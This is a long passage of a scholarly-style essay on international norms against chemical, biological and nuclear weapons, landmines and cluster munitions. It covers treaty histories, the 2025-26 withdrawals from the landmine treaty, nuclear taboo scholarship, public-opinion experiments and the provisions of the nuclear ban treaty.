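The Geneva Protocol did not ban stockpiling gas, and Germany, Britain and the United States all held large stocks during the Second World War. None of them used gas on the battlefield. Historians usually give three reasons: each side had threatened to retaliate, governments and the public abhorred gas, and armies were not ready to fight with it. Price and Tannenwald argue that armies were unprepared partly because legal and moral opposition had kept them from adopting gas as a standard weapon.

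Whatever the reasons, people later treated the restraint as a precedent. Price recounts that when American senators debated Iraq's gas attacks in the 1980s, they remarked that even Hitler had not used these weapons. (He had used gas to murder prisoners in camps, but not in battle.)

Germ weapons were the first of the four to come under a ban on possession. President Richard Nixon renounced them for the United States in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. Its Article IX committed the parties to keep negotiating on chemical weapons.

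Those talks took another twenty years. The Soviet Union resisted intrusive inspections until 1987. The United States wanted to keep 2 per cent of its stock until every state with chemical weapons had joined, but President George H. W. Bush dropped that demand in 1991. If his government had insisted on it, the treaty would have allowed some states to keep chemical weapons for some time, rather as the NPT does with nuclear weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 makes no such exception, so the states with the largest stocks had to destroy the most.

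The convention also restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that have not joined. American chemical companies, which would have lost exports if their country had stayed out, lobbied the Senate to ratify it. The same industry had helped start the scare of the 1920s in order to win tariffs.

The United States destroyed its last declared chemical munition in July 2023. By then, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) had verified the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes of chemical agent that governments had declared. Russia, which had declared the largest stock, finished destroying it in 2017. No other treaty has eliminated so large a declared stockpile of a whole category of weapon under international inspection. But the 72,304 tonnes include only what governments chose to declare. In 2018, months after Russia finished, someone poisoned the former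 Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal in England with a nerve agent of a type developed in the Soviet Union. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied it.

### What states did in secret

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and was one of the three governments that kept its official documents. Within two years it had set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that hid a germ weapons programme. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked in the programme, on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

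The Soviet Union expanded its germ weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, so a state can join a treaty that condemns a weapon and still acquire more of it. The convention had no inspectors, and talks to add a verification system collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. The stigma had some effect, since the Soviet government had to hide the programme and could not parade the weapons or openly threaten anyone with them. This reduced their value as a deterrent, but secrecy also gave the Soviet Union an advantage over states that had kept their word.

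On 21 August 2013, in a public violation of the ban on chemical weapons, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. President Barack Obama, who had warned the Syrian government against using such weapons, threatened air strikes. Under a deal between the United States and Russia, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals.

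That October, Price argued in *Taboo or Not Taboo* (Price, 2013) that the attack was strengthening the taboo. Both sides in the war denied responsibility, which suggested that neither could admit to using gas and still hope to be accepted as a legitimate government. He also thought that a taboo depends on people upholding it. In his magazine article, he contrasted Obama's response with that of the Reagan administration, which had played down Iraq's gas attacks.

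Later events were harder on the taboo than Price expected. International investigators concluded that Syrian government forces had used sarin again at Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and chlorine at Douma in 2018, years after Syria had joined the convention. The government kept denying the attacks. In 2021 the other parties suspended Syria's voting rights, a penalty they had never imposed before. The stigma was strong enough to make the government lie and, for a few months in 2013, to make it surrender most of its stock under threat of attack, but it did not stop a government fighting to survive from using gas on its own towns.

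Some critics think the distinction between chemical and conventional weapons is misplaced, since conventional weapons had already killed more than 100,000 people in Syria without provoking a comparable response. Price replies that the world's failure to prevent most atrocities is no reason to regret the times it does react.

### Landmines: moving the negotiations elsewhere

Six non-governmental organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. The campaign collected evidence from aid workers and surgeons who had been treating mine victims in places such as Cambodia and Afghanistan. It based its case on principles that governments already accepted. The laws of war require soldiers to distinguish combatants from civilians, but a mine explodes under whoever steps on it, sometimes decades after the war ends.

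Price (1998) emphasises how campaigners reversed the burden of proof on landmines. They asked each government to explain in public why it needed mines, and many had no prepared answer. The International Committee of the Red Cross concluded in a 1996 study of 26 conflicts that mines had rarely been decisive. Defence ministries then had to show that mines, which they had always taken for granted, were worth the harm they did.

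The official forum for negotiating limits on landmines was the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus. In May 1996 they agreed on new restrictions for mines but no ban. That October the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a treaty that had not yet been negotiated. Only states that favoured a ban took part as full members in the negotiations at Oslo, where a two-thirds majority could settle disputes. The United States joined late, asked for an exception for Korea, and left when the others refused.

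Finnemore and Sikkink count 60 states supporting a landmine ban by May 1997, about a third of the world's total. France and Britain, both mine producers, joined them in mid-1997, and 122 states signed the ban treaty that December. The timing fits the tipping-point theory well, but the theory was partly built on this example, so the fit is not an independent test.

Norway repeated the method for cluster munitions. In late 2006, a few months after Israel scattered huge numbers of submunitions across southern Lebanon, the consensus forum failed to agree on negotiations. Norway then invited willing states to Oslo, and they adopted a treaty in Dublin in May 2008. Nuclear campaigners later copied the approach.

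Delegitimisation may not work for every weapon. Krause (2014), in *Transnational civil society activism and international security politics*, concludes that campaigns on security issues need high uncertainty about policy, an issue that can be presented in a new way, substantial resources and well-placed partners. The landmine campaign met all these conditions in the 1990s. The Cold War had just ended, few governments had a considered policy on mines, and Canada was willing to lead.

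### What changed, and for whom

The parties to the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Over fifty states once made anti-personnel mines, and Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), which summarises the campaign's annual *Landmine Monitor*, lists 15 states outside the treaty that still make them or keep the option to do so. Only five of these appear to be actively producing or developing mines: India, Myanmar, Poland, Russia and South Korea.

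Open trade in anti-personnel mines between governments almost disappeared in the 1990s, partly because of states that never joined the mine ban treaty. The United States stopped exporting these mines in 1992, before the treaty existed, and China announced limits on its own exports in 1996. But governments could reverse these policies. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025) records that the Biden administration sent anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in late 2024. The following year, the Trump administration removed earlier limits on American use. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026) quotes the monitor's finding that American forces may have scattered antivehicle mines in or near populated parts of Iran in March 2026. The treaty covers only anti-personnel mines, but the finding is still a sign of how far American caution about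 mines has receded.

Parties to the cluster munitions treaty have destroyed nearly 1.5 million of the weapons, which contained about 179 million submunitions. The last American manufacturer, Textron, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them, and the United States suspended deliveries to Saudi Arabia that year after the weapons had killed civilians in Yemen. Neither country belongs to the treaty, so these decisions are some of the better evidence that stigma can influence those outside it. The effect on the United States did not last, and from July 2023 it supplied cluster munitions to Ukraine, where both sides were already using them. Monitors recorded more than 1,100 people killed or injured by cluster munitions worldwide in 2022, the great majority in Ukraine. This was the highest total since their annual reports began in 2010.

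Casualty figures for mines are harder to interpret. In the 1990s campaigners often quoted a figure of more than 20,000 victims a year, but this was little more than a guess. The monitor's count, which also includes improvised mines and other unexploded ordnance, fell to roughly 3,500 in 2013. It has since doubled, to at least 6,929 in 2025.

About half of the victims in 2025 were in two countries that have never joined the treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports 1,891 victims in Myanmar, where the army and its opponents both lay mines, and 1,602 in Syria, where people are returning to contaminated land after the fall of the Assad government. Afghanistan had almost 500, the most of any treaty member. The total depends mainly on where wars are being fought and whether people have gone home, so neither the earlier fall nor the recent rise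 is a good measure of the treaty's effect.

The European withdrawals are also too recent to have raised the number of victims. None took effect before the last week of 2025, although The Straits Times' *Landmine casualties globally hit 4-year high as states exit ban treaty* (2025) listed them among the causes of the increase in 2024.

### The departures of 2025 and 2026

Lithuania became the first state to leave either treaty when its withdrawal from the Convention on Cluster Munitions took effect on 6 March 2025. Its parliament had voted to withdraw in July 2024. Lithuania had declared no stocks of cluster munitions, but its government argued that a small country bordering Russia could not safely rule out any means of defence while Russia used cluster munitions freely in Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland had never joined that convention.

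The landmine treaty lost more members. According to Human Rights Watch, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania filed their withdrawals on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. Each took effect six months later, the last in February 2026. All five governments cited the threat from Russia, which has never joined and has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine. They complained that a treaty binding all its members equally had left them without a weapon that their most likely enemy still had.

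Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because the treaty delays any withdrawal by a state at war until the war ends. In July 2025 it instead announced that it would "suspend the operation" of the treaty. Human Rights Watch calls this unlawful and considers Ukraine still fully bound. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) quotes the monitor as saying that Ukraine has been making and using mines, some of them 3D-printed or dropped from drones.

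Poland is going furthest among the states that left. It intends to buy almost 15 million anti-personnel mines from its own manufacturers, The National reports, and its officials have talked of exporting them to allies. Exports would damage the norm more than mines along one border, because they would make mines an ordinary item of trade between friendly governments again.

The five states that left the treaty have so far faced only minor consequences. At least 22 parties, the UN secretary-general, the Red Cross and more than a hundred Nobel laureates expressed concern, and some 80,000 Europeans signed a petition, but no government imposed penalties. All five belong to the European Union and NATO, and their allies had their own reasons to want that border defended.

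In November 2026 the landmine treaty had 162 parties, after Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga had joined. Lebanon joined during a conflict, which counts against the idea that only safe countries can give up mines. Even so, the norm against mines has not reached internalisation, the third of Finnemore and Sikkink's stages, because five democracies openly debated whether to readopt mines and decided to do so. No government has done anything similar with gas or germ weapons.

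### Did states give up only what they did not need?

Sceptics argue that states ban weapons they have little use for and justify the bans on moral grounds, and several of the cases fit. When Nixon gave up germ weapons in 1969, his advisers regarded them as slow and unpredictable, and the United States had nuclear weapons for retaliation. By 1985, eight years before the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress had ordered the army to destroy most of its ageing chemical stock. Many early supporters of the landmine ban neither made mines nor relied on them. The cluster munitions treaty exempts certain advanced weapons with fewer than ten submunitions, which some of the negotiating states already had and kept.

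Other cases do not fit so well. During the Second World War, Brigadier General Alden Waitt of the American army called gas "the most promising of all weapons" against Japanese soldiers dug into caves on Pacific islands. The United States lost thousands of men attacking those islands but did not use gas. Japan had chemical weapons and had used them in China, so Price and Tannenwald go too far in saying that there was no threat of retaliation in kind. But by 1945 Japan had little ability to strike back with gas, and fear of retaliation explains little of the American restraint at that stage. Britain gave up cluster munitions in 2008, although it had used them in Iraq five years earlier and its defence ministry wanted to keep some.

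The usefulness of a weapon isn't fixed, either. American officials thought germ weapons nearly worthless at about the time that Soviet officials decided to spend a fortune on them. Armies usually improve a new weapon, train with it and find the situations that suit it. Price argues that the stigma interrupted this process for gas. If he is right, the norm caused part of the low military value that sceptics point to, so they can't use that part to explain the norm away. But better explosives and guided weapons would have replaced gas for some purposes anyway.

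A more careful version of the objection holds up better. A norm can persuade governments to give up a useful weapon when they have substitutes and do not expect to be attacked soon, but it may not hold once they expect an attack. Finland is the clearest example. Its army valued mines for defending a land border with Russia of more than 1,300 kilometres, and it stayed out of the treaty for over a decade. It joined in 2012, under pressure from other European states and with a promise of money for replacement weapons, and had destroyed more than a million mines by the end of 2015. It left the treaty in January 2026. According to The National, Finland plans to start producing anti-personnel mines in 2028 and wants a million of them.

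## Does a norm against using a weapon weaken or protect the right to hold it?

No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, yet nine states still keep them. The norm against using them has made it harder for leaders to order a nuclear strike, but it has done much less to weaken the claim to hold an arsenal. The main reason is that the norm is against striking first, and most holders say they keep their weapons to strike back. Some also cite their restraint as a reason to trust them with an arsenal.

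### The case for a taboo

Tannenwald's 1999 article *The Nuclear Taboo* argues that deterrence alone cannot explain this record of non-use. Fear of retaliation may explain why the United States and the Soviet Union did not attack each other after the late 1950s, when American cities became vulnerable. It does not explain why the United States lost in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, without using nuclear weapons against enemies that had none. States without nuclear weapons also did not seem to be very afraid of nuclear attack. China attacked American forces in Korea in 1950, and Argentina fought Britain over the Falklands in 1982. Tannenwald suggests that they may have counted on the norm to protect them.

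Her evidence comes from American decisions in four wars when the United States had little reason to fear nuclear retaliation. She looked for officials who treated nuclear use as wrong in itself, not just as useless or against American interests, and asked which side in each debate had to justify its position.

In 1945 few officials had doubts about using the atomic bomb. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, later wrote that it had seemed "as legitimate as any other" explosive weapon. By the Korean War this view had begun to change. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had military objections to using the bomb, including a small stockpile and a shortage of good targets, but a State Department officer also warned in November 1950 that world opinion would react differently to an atomic attack than to a conventional one with identical results.

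Some of the best evidence for the norm comes from officials who wanted to get rid of it. In March 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower agreed with his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would have to be destroyed "somehow or other". Dulles admitted that the United States could not use an atomic bomb given world opinion at the time. They were speaking privately to their own advisers at the National Security Council, so they had no foreign audience to impress. But in May the same council approved a plan for atomic attacks on China if the peace talks failed. China accepted terms a few weeks later, which Tannenwald acknowledges was partly good fortune.

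During the Vietnam War, Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at the RAND Corporation, described to State Department planners some designs in which a nuclear explosion would only propel metal projectiles or conventional weapons. The planners opposed even these designs, including a version in which the explosion would happen in the United States. This looks like a taboo, because they objected regardless of the physical effects. President Richard Nixon had fewer scruples. In 1969 his staff planned an offensive called Duck Hook that may have included nuclear strikes on supply routes, but he cancelled it after huge protests against the war.

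By the Gulf War of 1991, officials were defending the norm themselves. In December 1990, President George H. W. Bush decided not to retaliate with nuclear weapons even if Iraq used gas. His chief of staff, John Sununu, reportedly said of nuclear use, "we just don't do things like that".

All four cases are American, and Tannenwald concedes that an open democracy may be an easy place to find norms affecting decisions. The Gulf War was also a weak test, since the coalition could win without nuclear weapons. She replies that leaders saw conventional weapons as the proper alternative only because nuclear weapons were already stigmatised.

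### Taboo or tradition?

The political scientist T. V. Paul accepts much of this history but thinks "taboo" is too strong a word. He points out in *Taboo or tradition?* (2010) that a taboo forbids people even to discuss breaking it, whereas nuclear-armed states have military plans to use their weapons and have considered doing so in several crises. Goddard and Larkin's *Nuclear Shibboleths* (2024) gives an example from the Berlin crisis of 1961, when advisers showed President John F. Kennedy a plan for four phases of escalation that ended in general nuclear war.

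Paul prefers to speak of a tradition of non-use. In his account, a nuclear attack would be so horrifying that it would badly damage the attacker's reputation. Leaders foresee this and deter themselves, and each decision to hold back strengthens the tradition. But they are still weighing consequences, so a desperate government could decide to accept the damage to its reputation. Paul worried that the United States, Russia, Britain and France had already widened the conditions for using nuclear weapons to include pre-emption and attacks on "rogue" states.

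The two accounts overlap more than their names suggest. A nuclear strike would damage a government's reputation only if other people thought it was wrong, so Paul's tradition also depends on a norm. Tannenwald says the taboo is "not (yet) a fully robust norm" and that it affected Eisenhower and Nixon mainly through the political damage that breaking it would do. Eisenhower's plan for China fits Paul's account better, while the reaction to Cohen's designs fits Tannenwald's.

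### What people say when they have to choose

American approval of the atomic bombings of Japan fell from 85 per cent just after the war to 45 per cent by 2015, according to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*. Although this looks like a growing moral aversion, the polls did not measure what people would give up to avoid using the bomb. Later researchers designed experiments to measure this.

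In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) gave Americans a scenario in which the United States could attack a terrorist group's nuclear weapons laboratory in Syria with conventional or nuclear weapons, and varied the chance that each would destroy it. When both were equally likely to succeed, about a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear strike. When the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed as the conventional one, about half did. They concluded that the public had only a weak aversion to nuclear use and judged it mostly by its military usefulness.

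Two of them, Sagan and Valentino, then recreated the dilemma of 1945. In July 2015 they showed a representative sample of Americans a news story in which Iran attacked an American warship and Congress declared war (Stanford News, 2017). The president could order a march on Tehran, which was expected to kill 20,000 American soldiers, or try to shock Iran into surrender by dropping a nuclear bomb on a city. According to Sagan's figures, reported by The Harvard Crimson (2017), 60 per cent approved of a strike that killed 100,000 Iranian civilians, and almost 60 per cent still approved when the number was two million. When respondents had to say which option they preferred, slightly under half chose the larger strike. Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, concluded that Americans had developed no moral taboo against using nuclear weapons or killing civilians.

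In the newest version, *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) divided 2,957 Americans among fourteen online surveys in autumn 2024. The expected American losses ranged from 100 to 40,000 soldiers, and the nuclear strike would kill either 100,000 or two million Iranian civilians. Two surveys mentioned no military losses, only political opposition to a long war.

Support for a strike rose with the number of soldiers it would save, but even an expected loss of 100 soldiers produced significant support for killing two million people. Support was lower when the article did not mention losses. More people supported a strike that cut American deaths from 8,000 to zero than one that cut them from 20,000 to 12,000, although both would save the same number of soldiers. Slovic and his colleagues found that people appalled by a strike that would kill thousands might accept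 it as a "lesser evil" beside one that would kill millions. If people held a firm taboo, these differences should not change their answers.

Dulles worried a great deal about foreign opinion, but this fear may also be less well founded than he thought. In 1950 an American policy paper, NSC 68, predicted that Americans would probably rally behind a nuclear war with the Soviet Union but that a larger share of people abroad would doubt it was just. Schwartz (2024) tested this kind of assumption in the United States and India by varying which country used the weapon. He reported in Lawfare that between 37 and 54 per cent supported nuclear use even when a foreign country carried it out, and that support was no lower for an ally or partner than for the respondent's own government. But the targets in his scenarios had no nuclear weapons, and he surveyed only countries that have them. People in countries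 without them, such as Mexico or Indonesia, might have answered differently.

Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that such experiments use fictitious scenarios without real political stakes. Respondents suffer no consequences for choosing the bomb and, unlike presidents, hear no opposition leader, general or foreign ally arguing against it. The experiments are therefore better evidence of whether a public would punish its leaders than of whether leaders would order a strike. Their findings about the public still count against the norm, because Nixon held back partly for fear of public outrage.

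### Does condemning use undermine possession?

A nuclear arsenal deters an attack only if the possible attacker thinks its owner might use it. If everyone came to see nuclear use as unacceptable, threats to use the weapons would become hard to believe, and governments would struggle to justify the cost of keeping them. Tannenwald suggests at the end of her article that people may one day see any nuclear deterrence as illegitimate.

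Governments have usually responded differently. In the same discussion in 1953, Dulles complained that the United States was "spending such vast sums on the production of weapons we cannot use". He concluded that it should try to change public feeling rather than stop making the weapons. Tannenwald also thinks that as American threats became less believable, partly because of the norm, officials sought more weapons and more elaborate strategies to make them believable again. If she is right, the norm helped drive the arms build-up.

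Deterrence can also work when leaders do not intend to carry out the threat. Robert McNamara, secretary of defence under Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson, said he had privately advised both presidents never to use nuclear weapons first, and that they had agreed. Official policy was still to threaten first use. In January 1991 the Bush administration made a veiled nuclear threat to Iraq that its leaders knew was a bluff. An enemy cannot be sure what a president has privately decided, and that uncertainty may deter it.

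Some officials saw no contradiction. Paul Nitze, who advised several American presidents on nuclear strategy, considered atomic weapons "offensive to all morality" but wanted the United States to keep them. Pauly's *Containing the Atom* finds that he could threaten retaliation and still set a very high barrier to use. His position is consistent if the norm covers only first use, which is how Tannenwald defines it. The International Court of Justice also did not exclude this position in 1996, when it declined to rule on the policy of deterrence.

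### The responsible nuclear state

The opposing argument is that a norm of restraint makes possession more respectable. Once people judge nuclear-armed states by how carefully they behave, a careful state can present itself as a responsible holder. The debate then turns to which states are fit to have the weapons, which assumes that some are. American officials spoke of India as a responsible holder in 2005.

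In the Gulf War, for example, the side with nuclear weapons could claim to be the civilised one because the norm was against using them, not having them. People who wanted to condemn Saddam Hussein said that "only a barbarian would use nuclear weapons". Iraq had none, while the United States and its allies had nearly a thousand aboard ships in the region. They justified the war partly by the need to destroy Iraq's nuclear programme.

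Tannenwald makes the related argument that a norm can shield some practices from criticism by directing disapproval at another. Her example is the conventional bombing of Iraq, which wrecked electricity and water systems and indirectly killed many civilians, but did not attract the condemnation that a small nuclear weapon would have. She does not apply the argument to possession, but possession could benefit in the same way, since an unused arsenal gives people little to protest about.

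In Tannenwald's history, peace movements and governments without nuclear weapons promoted the norm against using them while American officials resisted it. In a later article, she sets out the sceptical view that any tradition of non-use would simply reflect the interests of the most powerful nuclear states, but her history is evidence against this as an explanation of the norm's origins. American officials embraced the norm only later, when their conventional forces were strong enough to win without nuclear weapons, which made it easy for them to observe and useful to cite against others.

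### The joint statement of January 2022

On 3 January 2022 the leaders of the five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers jointly affirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a sentence Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had first agreed on in 1985. Many governments without nuclear weapons had asked for such a declaration. An NPT review conference had been due to open the next day, but the pandemic had just forced its postponement.

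After condemning nuclear war, the statement defended possession. The five leaders declared that nuclear weapons, for as long as they exist, "should serve defensive purposes, deter aggression, and prevent war", and that their further spread must be prevented. They repeated their commitment to Article VI, the treaty's disarmament clause, but set no date and offered no new reductions. They also did not promise never to use nuclear weapons first, and a government could argue that a single limited strike is not a "nuclear war".

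Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later. President Vladimir Putin warned that outsiders who interfered would face consequences they had never seen in their history, and then put his nuclear forces on a higher state of alert. He could claim to be acting within the statement, since he was using the weapons to deter other countries from intervening. That November the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes six nuclear-armed states, declared the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". Taken literally, this would condemn deterrence, but none of the six changed its policy on holding the weapons. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents also addressed use but not possession when they agreed that humans, not artificial intelligence, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

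### No-first-use pledges

A promise never to use nuclear weapons first goes further than the joint statement, because it rules out some of the threats that a state could make with its arsenal. China made this promise on the day of its first nuclear test in 1964. India adopted a similar policy after its 1998 tests, but later reserved the right to answer a chemical or biological attack with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union pledged no first use in 1982, and Russia dropped the pledge in 1993.

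No-first-use pledges challenge one common justification for nuclear weapons. Many states that rely on US nuclear protection want the United States to be able to use nuclear weapons first if a stronger conventional army attacks them. The Obama administration considered a no-first-use pledge in 2016, and the Biden administration reviewed the idea before its 2022 nuclear policy statement. Both decided against it after Japan and other allies objected. These objections suggest that allies expected a pledge to have practical effects.

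But a no-first-use pledge makes the remaining justification, retaliation, easier to defend. China can say that its weapons threaten only those who attack it with nuclear weapons first, and its pledge does not limit how many it may build. While the pledge stayed the same, China's arsenal grew from about 320 warheads in 2020 to about 600 in 2025, according to estimates by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

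Other governments also cannot reliably check a promise about intentions, because the same missile can be used to strike first or to retaliate. Many Western officials disbelieved the Soviet no-first-use pledge, and East German documents that emerged after the Cold War showed that the Warsaw Pact had planned for early nuclear use. *Does the Nuclear Taboo Constrain India and Pakistan?*, published by the Indian disarmament coalition CNDP, reports Tannenwald's view that India is drifting away from its no-first-use policy towards a more aggressive posture. She considers the taboo weak in Pakistan, where people see nuclear weapons as the ultimate defence against India.

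If every nuclear-armed state made the pledge and the others believed it, each would need its arsenal only because the others had theirs. That would strengthen the case for eliminating the arsenals together, but it would not give any single state a reason to disarm first, and each could cite the remaining arsenals as a reason to wait. The parties to the Geneva Protocol were in much the same position with gas after 1925.

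*Normative Factors in U.S. Nuclear Policy*, a thesis by Preczewski, a US Army captain, finds that norms influence policy on possessing nuclear weapons as well as on using them, but not necessarily in the same way. A norm against use can make leaders hesitate, limit the situations in which they would consider a strike, and help critics argue that the weapons are a waste of money. It cannot make possession illegitimate while people still accept retaliation as a good reason to have the weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention removed retaliation as a reason to hold chemical weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has given it up as a reason to hold nuclear ones.

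## How does the nuclear ban treaty try to make possession illegitimate?

The TPNW forbids its parties to possess nuclear weapons, to threaten anyone with them or to help others do so, and it makes no exception for retaliation. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, so the treaty does not oblige any of them to disarm. Its supporters expect it to work indirectly, by changing what parliaments, voters, banks and allies are willing to accept. To succeed, this would require people in the armed states to adopt a judgement their governments reject and to have enough political freedom to act on it.

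### From a conference phrase to a treaty

In 2010 the parties to the NPT, including its five recognised nuclear powers, expressed deep concern about the "catastrophic humanitarian consequences" of using nuclear weapons. Governments without the weapons had pressed for this language, and some of them then built a diplomatic campaign on it, known as the humanitarian initiative. They based their case on what a nuclear explosion does to people and the environment, regardless of who causes it or why.

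Norway hosted a conference on these effects in Oslo in March 2013, followed by Mexico in Nayarit in February 2014 and Austria in Vienna that December. *The potential stigmatizing effect of the Treaty* (Sauer and Reveraert, 2018) reports that France, Russia, Israel and North Korea attended none of them, while the United States and Britain attended only the Vienna conference. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), which peace groups had founded in 2007 on the model of the landmine campaign, organised support outside governments.

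In Vienna the Austrian government pledged to help "stigmatise, prohibit and eliminate" nuclear weapons. The UN General Assembly adopted this Humanitarian Pledge as a resolution in December 2015, and about 125 states had signed it by 2016. The order of the verbs matters because supporters expected disapproval and a legal ban to help bring about elimination.

A General Assembly committee voted in October 2016 to open negotiations. North Korea voted in favour, China, India and Pakistan abstained, and the other five nuclear-armed states voted against. All nine then boycotted the talks. On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the treaty. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to take part, voted against it, and Singapore abstained.

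### What Article 1 forbids

Under Article 1 of the treaty text published by the International Committee of the Red Cross, each party undertakes "never under any circumstances" to do anything listed in the article's seven clauses.

Clause (a) forbids developing, testing, producing, acquiring or possessing nuclear weapons. Like the NPT, it also applies to nuclear explosives that are not meant as weapons. Clause (b) forbids transferring the weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and clause (c) forbids receiving either from anyone. Much of this wording comes from Articles I and II of the NPT, but the drafters applied all of it to every party and added the ban on possession.

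Clause (d) forbids both use and threats of use. Matthew Harries of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, in the same collection as Ritchie, notes that campaigners wanted the ban on threats to outlaw deterrence. In the preamble, the parties also hold that any use of nuclear weapons would violate the laws of war, which leaves no room for retaliation. The International Court of Justice, by contrast, could not decide in 1996 whether use would be lawful in extreme self-defence.

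Clause (e) forbids parties to assist, encourage or induce anyone to do what the treaty prohibits. Under the general law of state responsibility, helping another state is wrongful only if that state is breaking a rule that binds it. Clause (e) has no such limit, so a party may not help the United States threaten a nuclear strike, even though the treaty does not bind the United States. Clause (f) forbids parties to seek or receive help with a prohibited activity. Harries concludes that the bans on threats and encouragement, read together, "must surely" cover reliance on an ally's nuclear guarantee.

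Clause (g) forbids parties from letting anyone station, install or deploy nuclear weapons on their territory. If the five NATO members that host American nuclear bombs joined the treaty, they would have to return the bombs to the United States.

The negotiators left out a ban on transit, which would have required parties to turn away American submarines and aircraft that might be carrying nuclear weapons. Some governments said they would treat transit as forbidden assistance anyway. Unlike the Convention on Cluster Munitions, the treaty also has no clause protecting ordinary military cooperation with states outside it. This worried Sweden, which voted for the treaty in 2017 but exercised regularly with NATO forces. The American defence secretary, James Mattis, reportedly warned the Swedish government that joining would harm defence cooperation. Emil Dall of the Royal United Services Institute,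 a British defence think tank, thought Sweden could reasonably answer that only the nuclear part of NATO's collective defence counted as forbidden encouragement. Sweden never signed, and it joined NATO in 2024.

### How a nuclear-armed state could join

Article 4 gives a nuclear-armed state two ways to join. It can eliminate its weapons programme before joining, and then cooperate with an international authority that verifies the elimination. Or it can join while it still has the weapons, but it must then take them off operational status immediately and submit a plan within 60 days for eliminating the whole programme. The authority negotiates the plan with the state, and the other parties approve it. In 2022 the first meeting of the parties set a ten-year deadline for destroying the weapons, which can be extended by up to five years. A country hosting another state's weapons can also join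 while it still has them, but must then have them removed within 90 days.

Unlike the NPT, the treaty does not give states a permanent status based on their past. If Britain disarmed and joined, the same prohibitions would apply to it as to Ireland. It would still face stricter inspections and, because it has tested nuclear weapons, a heavier duty to help victims.

Parties may not attach reservations to the treaty. They may withdraw if they decide that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised their supreme interests, but they must give twelve months' notice, compared with three under the NPT, and cannot leave while they are at war. The right to withdraw is still hard to reconcile with the treaty's promise of "never under any circumstances", and the European states that left the landmine treaty had made an equally absolute promise.

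### Other treaties, and duties to victims

Article 18 of the TPNW preserves the parties' duties under existing agreements "where those obligations are consistent with the Treaty". This creates no obvious conflict with the NPT, which does not require any state to possess nuclear weapons. Military alliances are a harder case. The North Atlantic Treaty does not mention nuclear weapons, but a NATO member that joined the TPNW could not use Article 18 to justify staying in the alliance's nuclear planning.

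Articles 6 and 7 require each party to provide medical care, rehabilitation and psychological support to people under its jurisdiction whom nuclear weapons have harmed, and to take steps to clean up contaminated land. These duties therefore fall first on countries where other states tested their bombs, such as Kazakhstan, used by the Soviet Union, and Kiribati, used by Britain and the United States. Parties that are able to help must do so. A party that has used or tested nuclear weapons has a specific responsibility to assist, but no such state has joined so far.

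These articles also help the campaign to change beliefs by keeping the people harmed by the weapons central to the parties' meetings. The United Nations' *Draft report of the third Meeting of States Parties to the Treaty* (2025) lists one representative of Japan's atomic bomb survivors and one of affected communities among the speakers at the opening session.

### Working through everyone else

Ritchie's case for the treaty begins with a criticism of earlier disarmament diplomacy. After the Cold War, governments mostly discussed how many weapons the five recognised nuclear-weapon states should have and when they might use them. Ritchie argues that this left the decisions to those five states and treated the danger as dependent on who had the weapons. A government could announce cuts and, in the same statement, reaffirm that it needed a nuclear deterrent. The ban's supporters want people to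 see the weapons as a liability for everyone, whoever holds them. States without nuclear weapons can pursue this aim without waiting for the holders to agree.

He accepts that the effect will be indirect and slow, and compares it to the end of the slave trade and of colonial rule. Governments defended both for a long time before giving them up, which shows that powerful states can change their minds about what is acceptable. But Britain, the strongest naval power of its day, turned against the slave trade early and used its fleet to suppress it, while no state of comparable strength supports the TPNW.

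Campaigners usually talk about stigmatising the weapons, and even supporters of nuclear weapons prefer this to stigmatising the states that have them. Sauer and Reveraert think the distinction defeats the purpose, which is to change how those states behave. They use a definition from the sociologists Bruce Link and Jo Phelan, in which stigma consists of labelling, stereotyping, separating "us" from "them", and loss of status. According to Link and Phelan, only people with power can impose stigma, which looks like a serious problem for a campaign directed at the most heavily armed states.

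Sauer and Reveraert base their answer on the philosopher Hannah Arendt's distinction between strength, which belongs to an individual, and power, which belongs to a group acting together. States without nuclear weapons had always been the majority, but had seldom organised as a group. This explains how they could write a treaty over the armed states' objections, but not how they could lower those states' status, since five of them have permanent seats on the Security Council.

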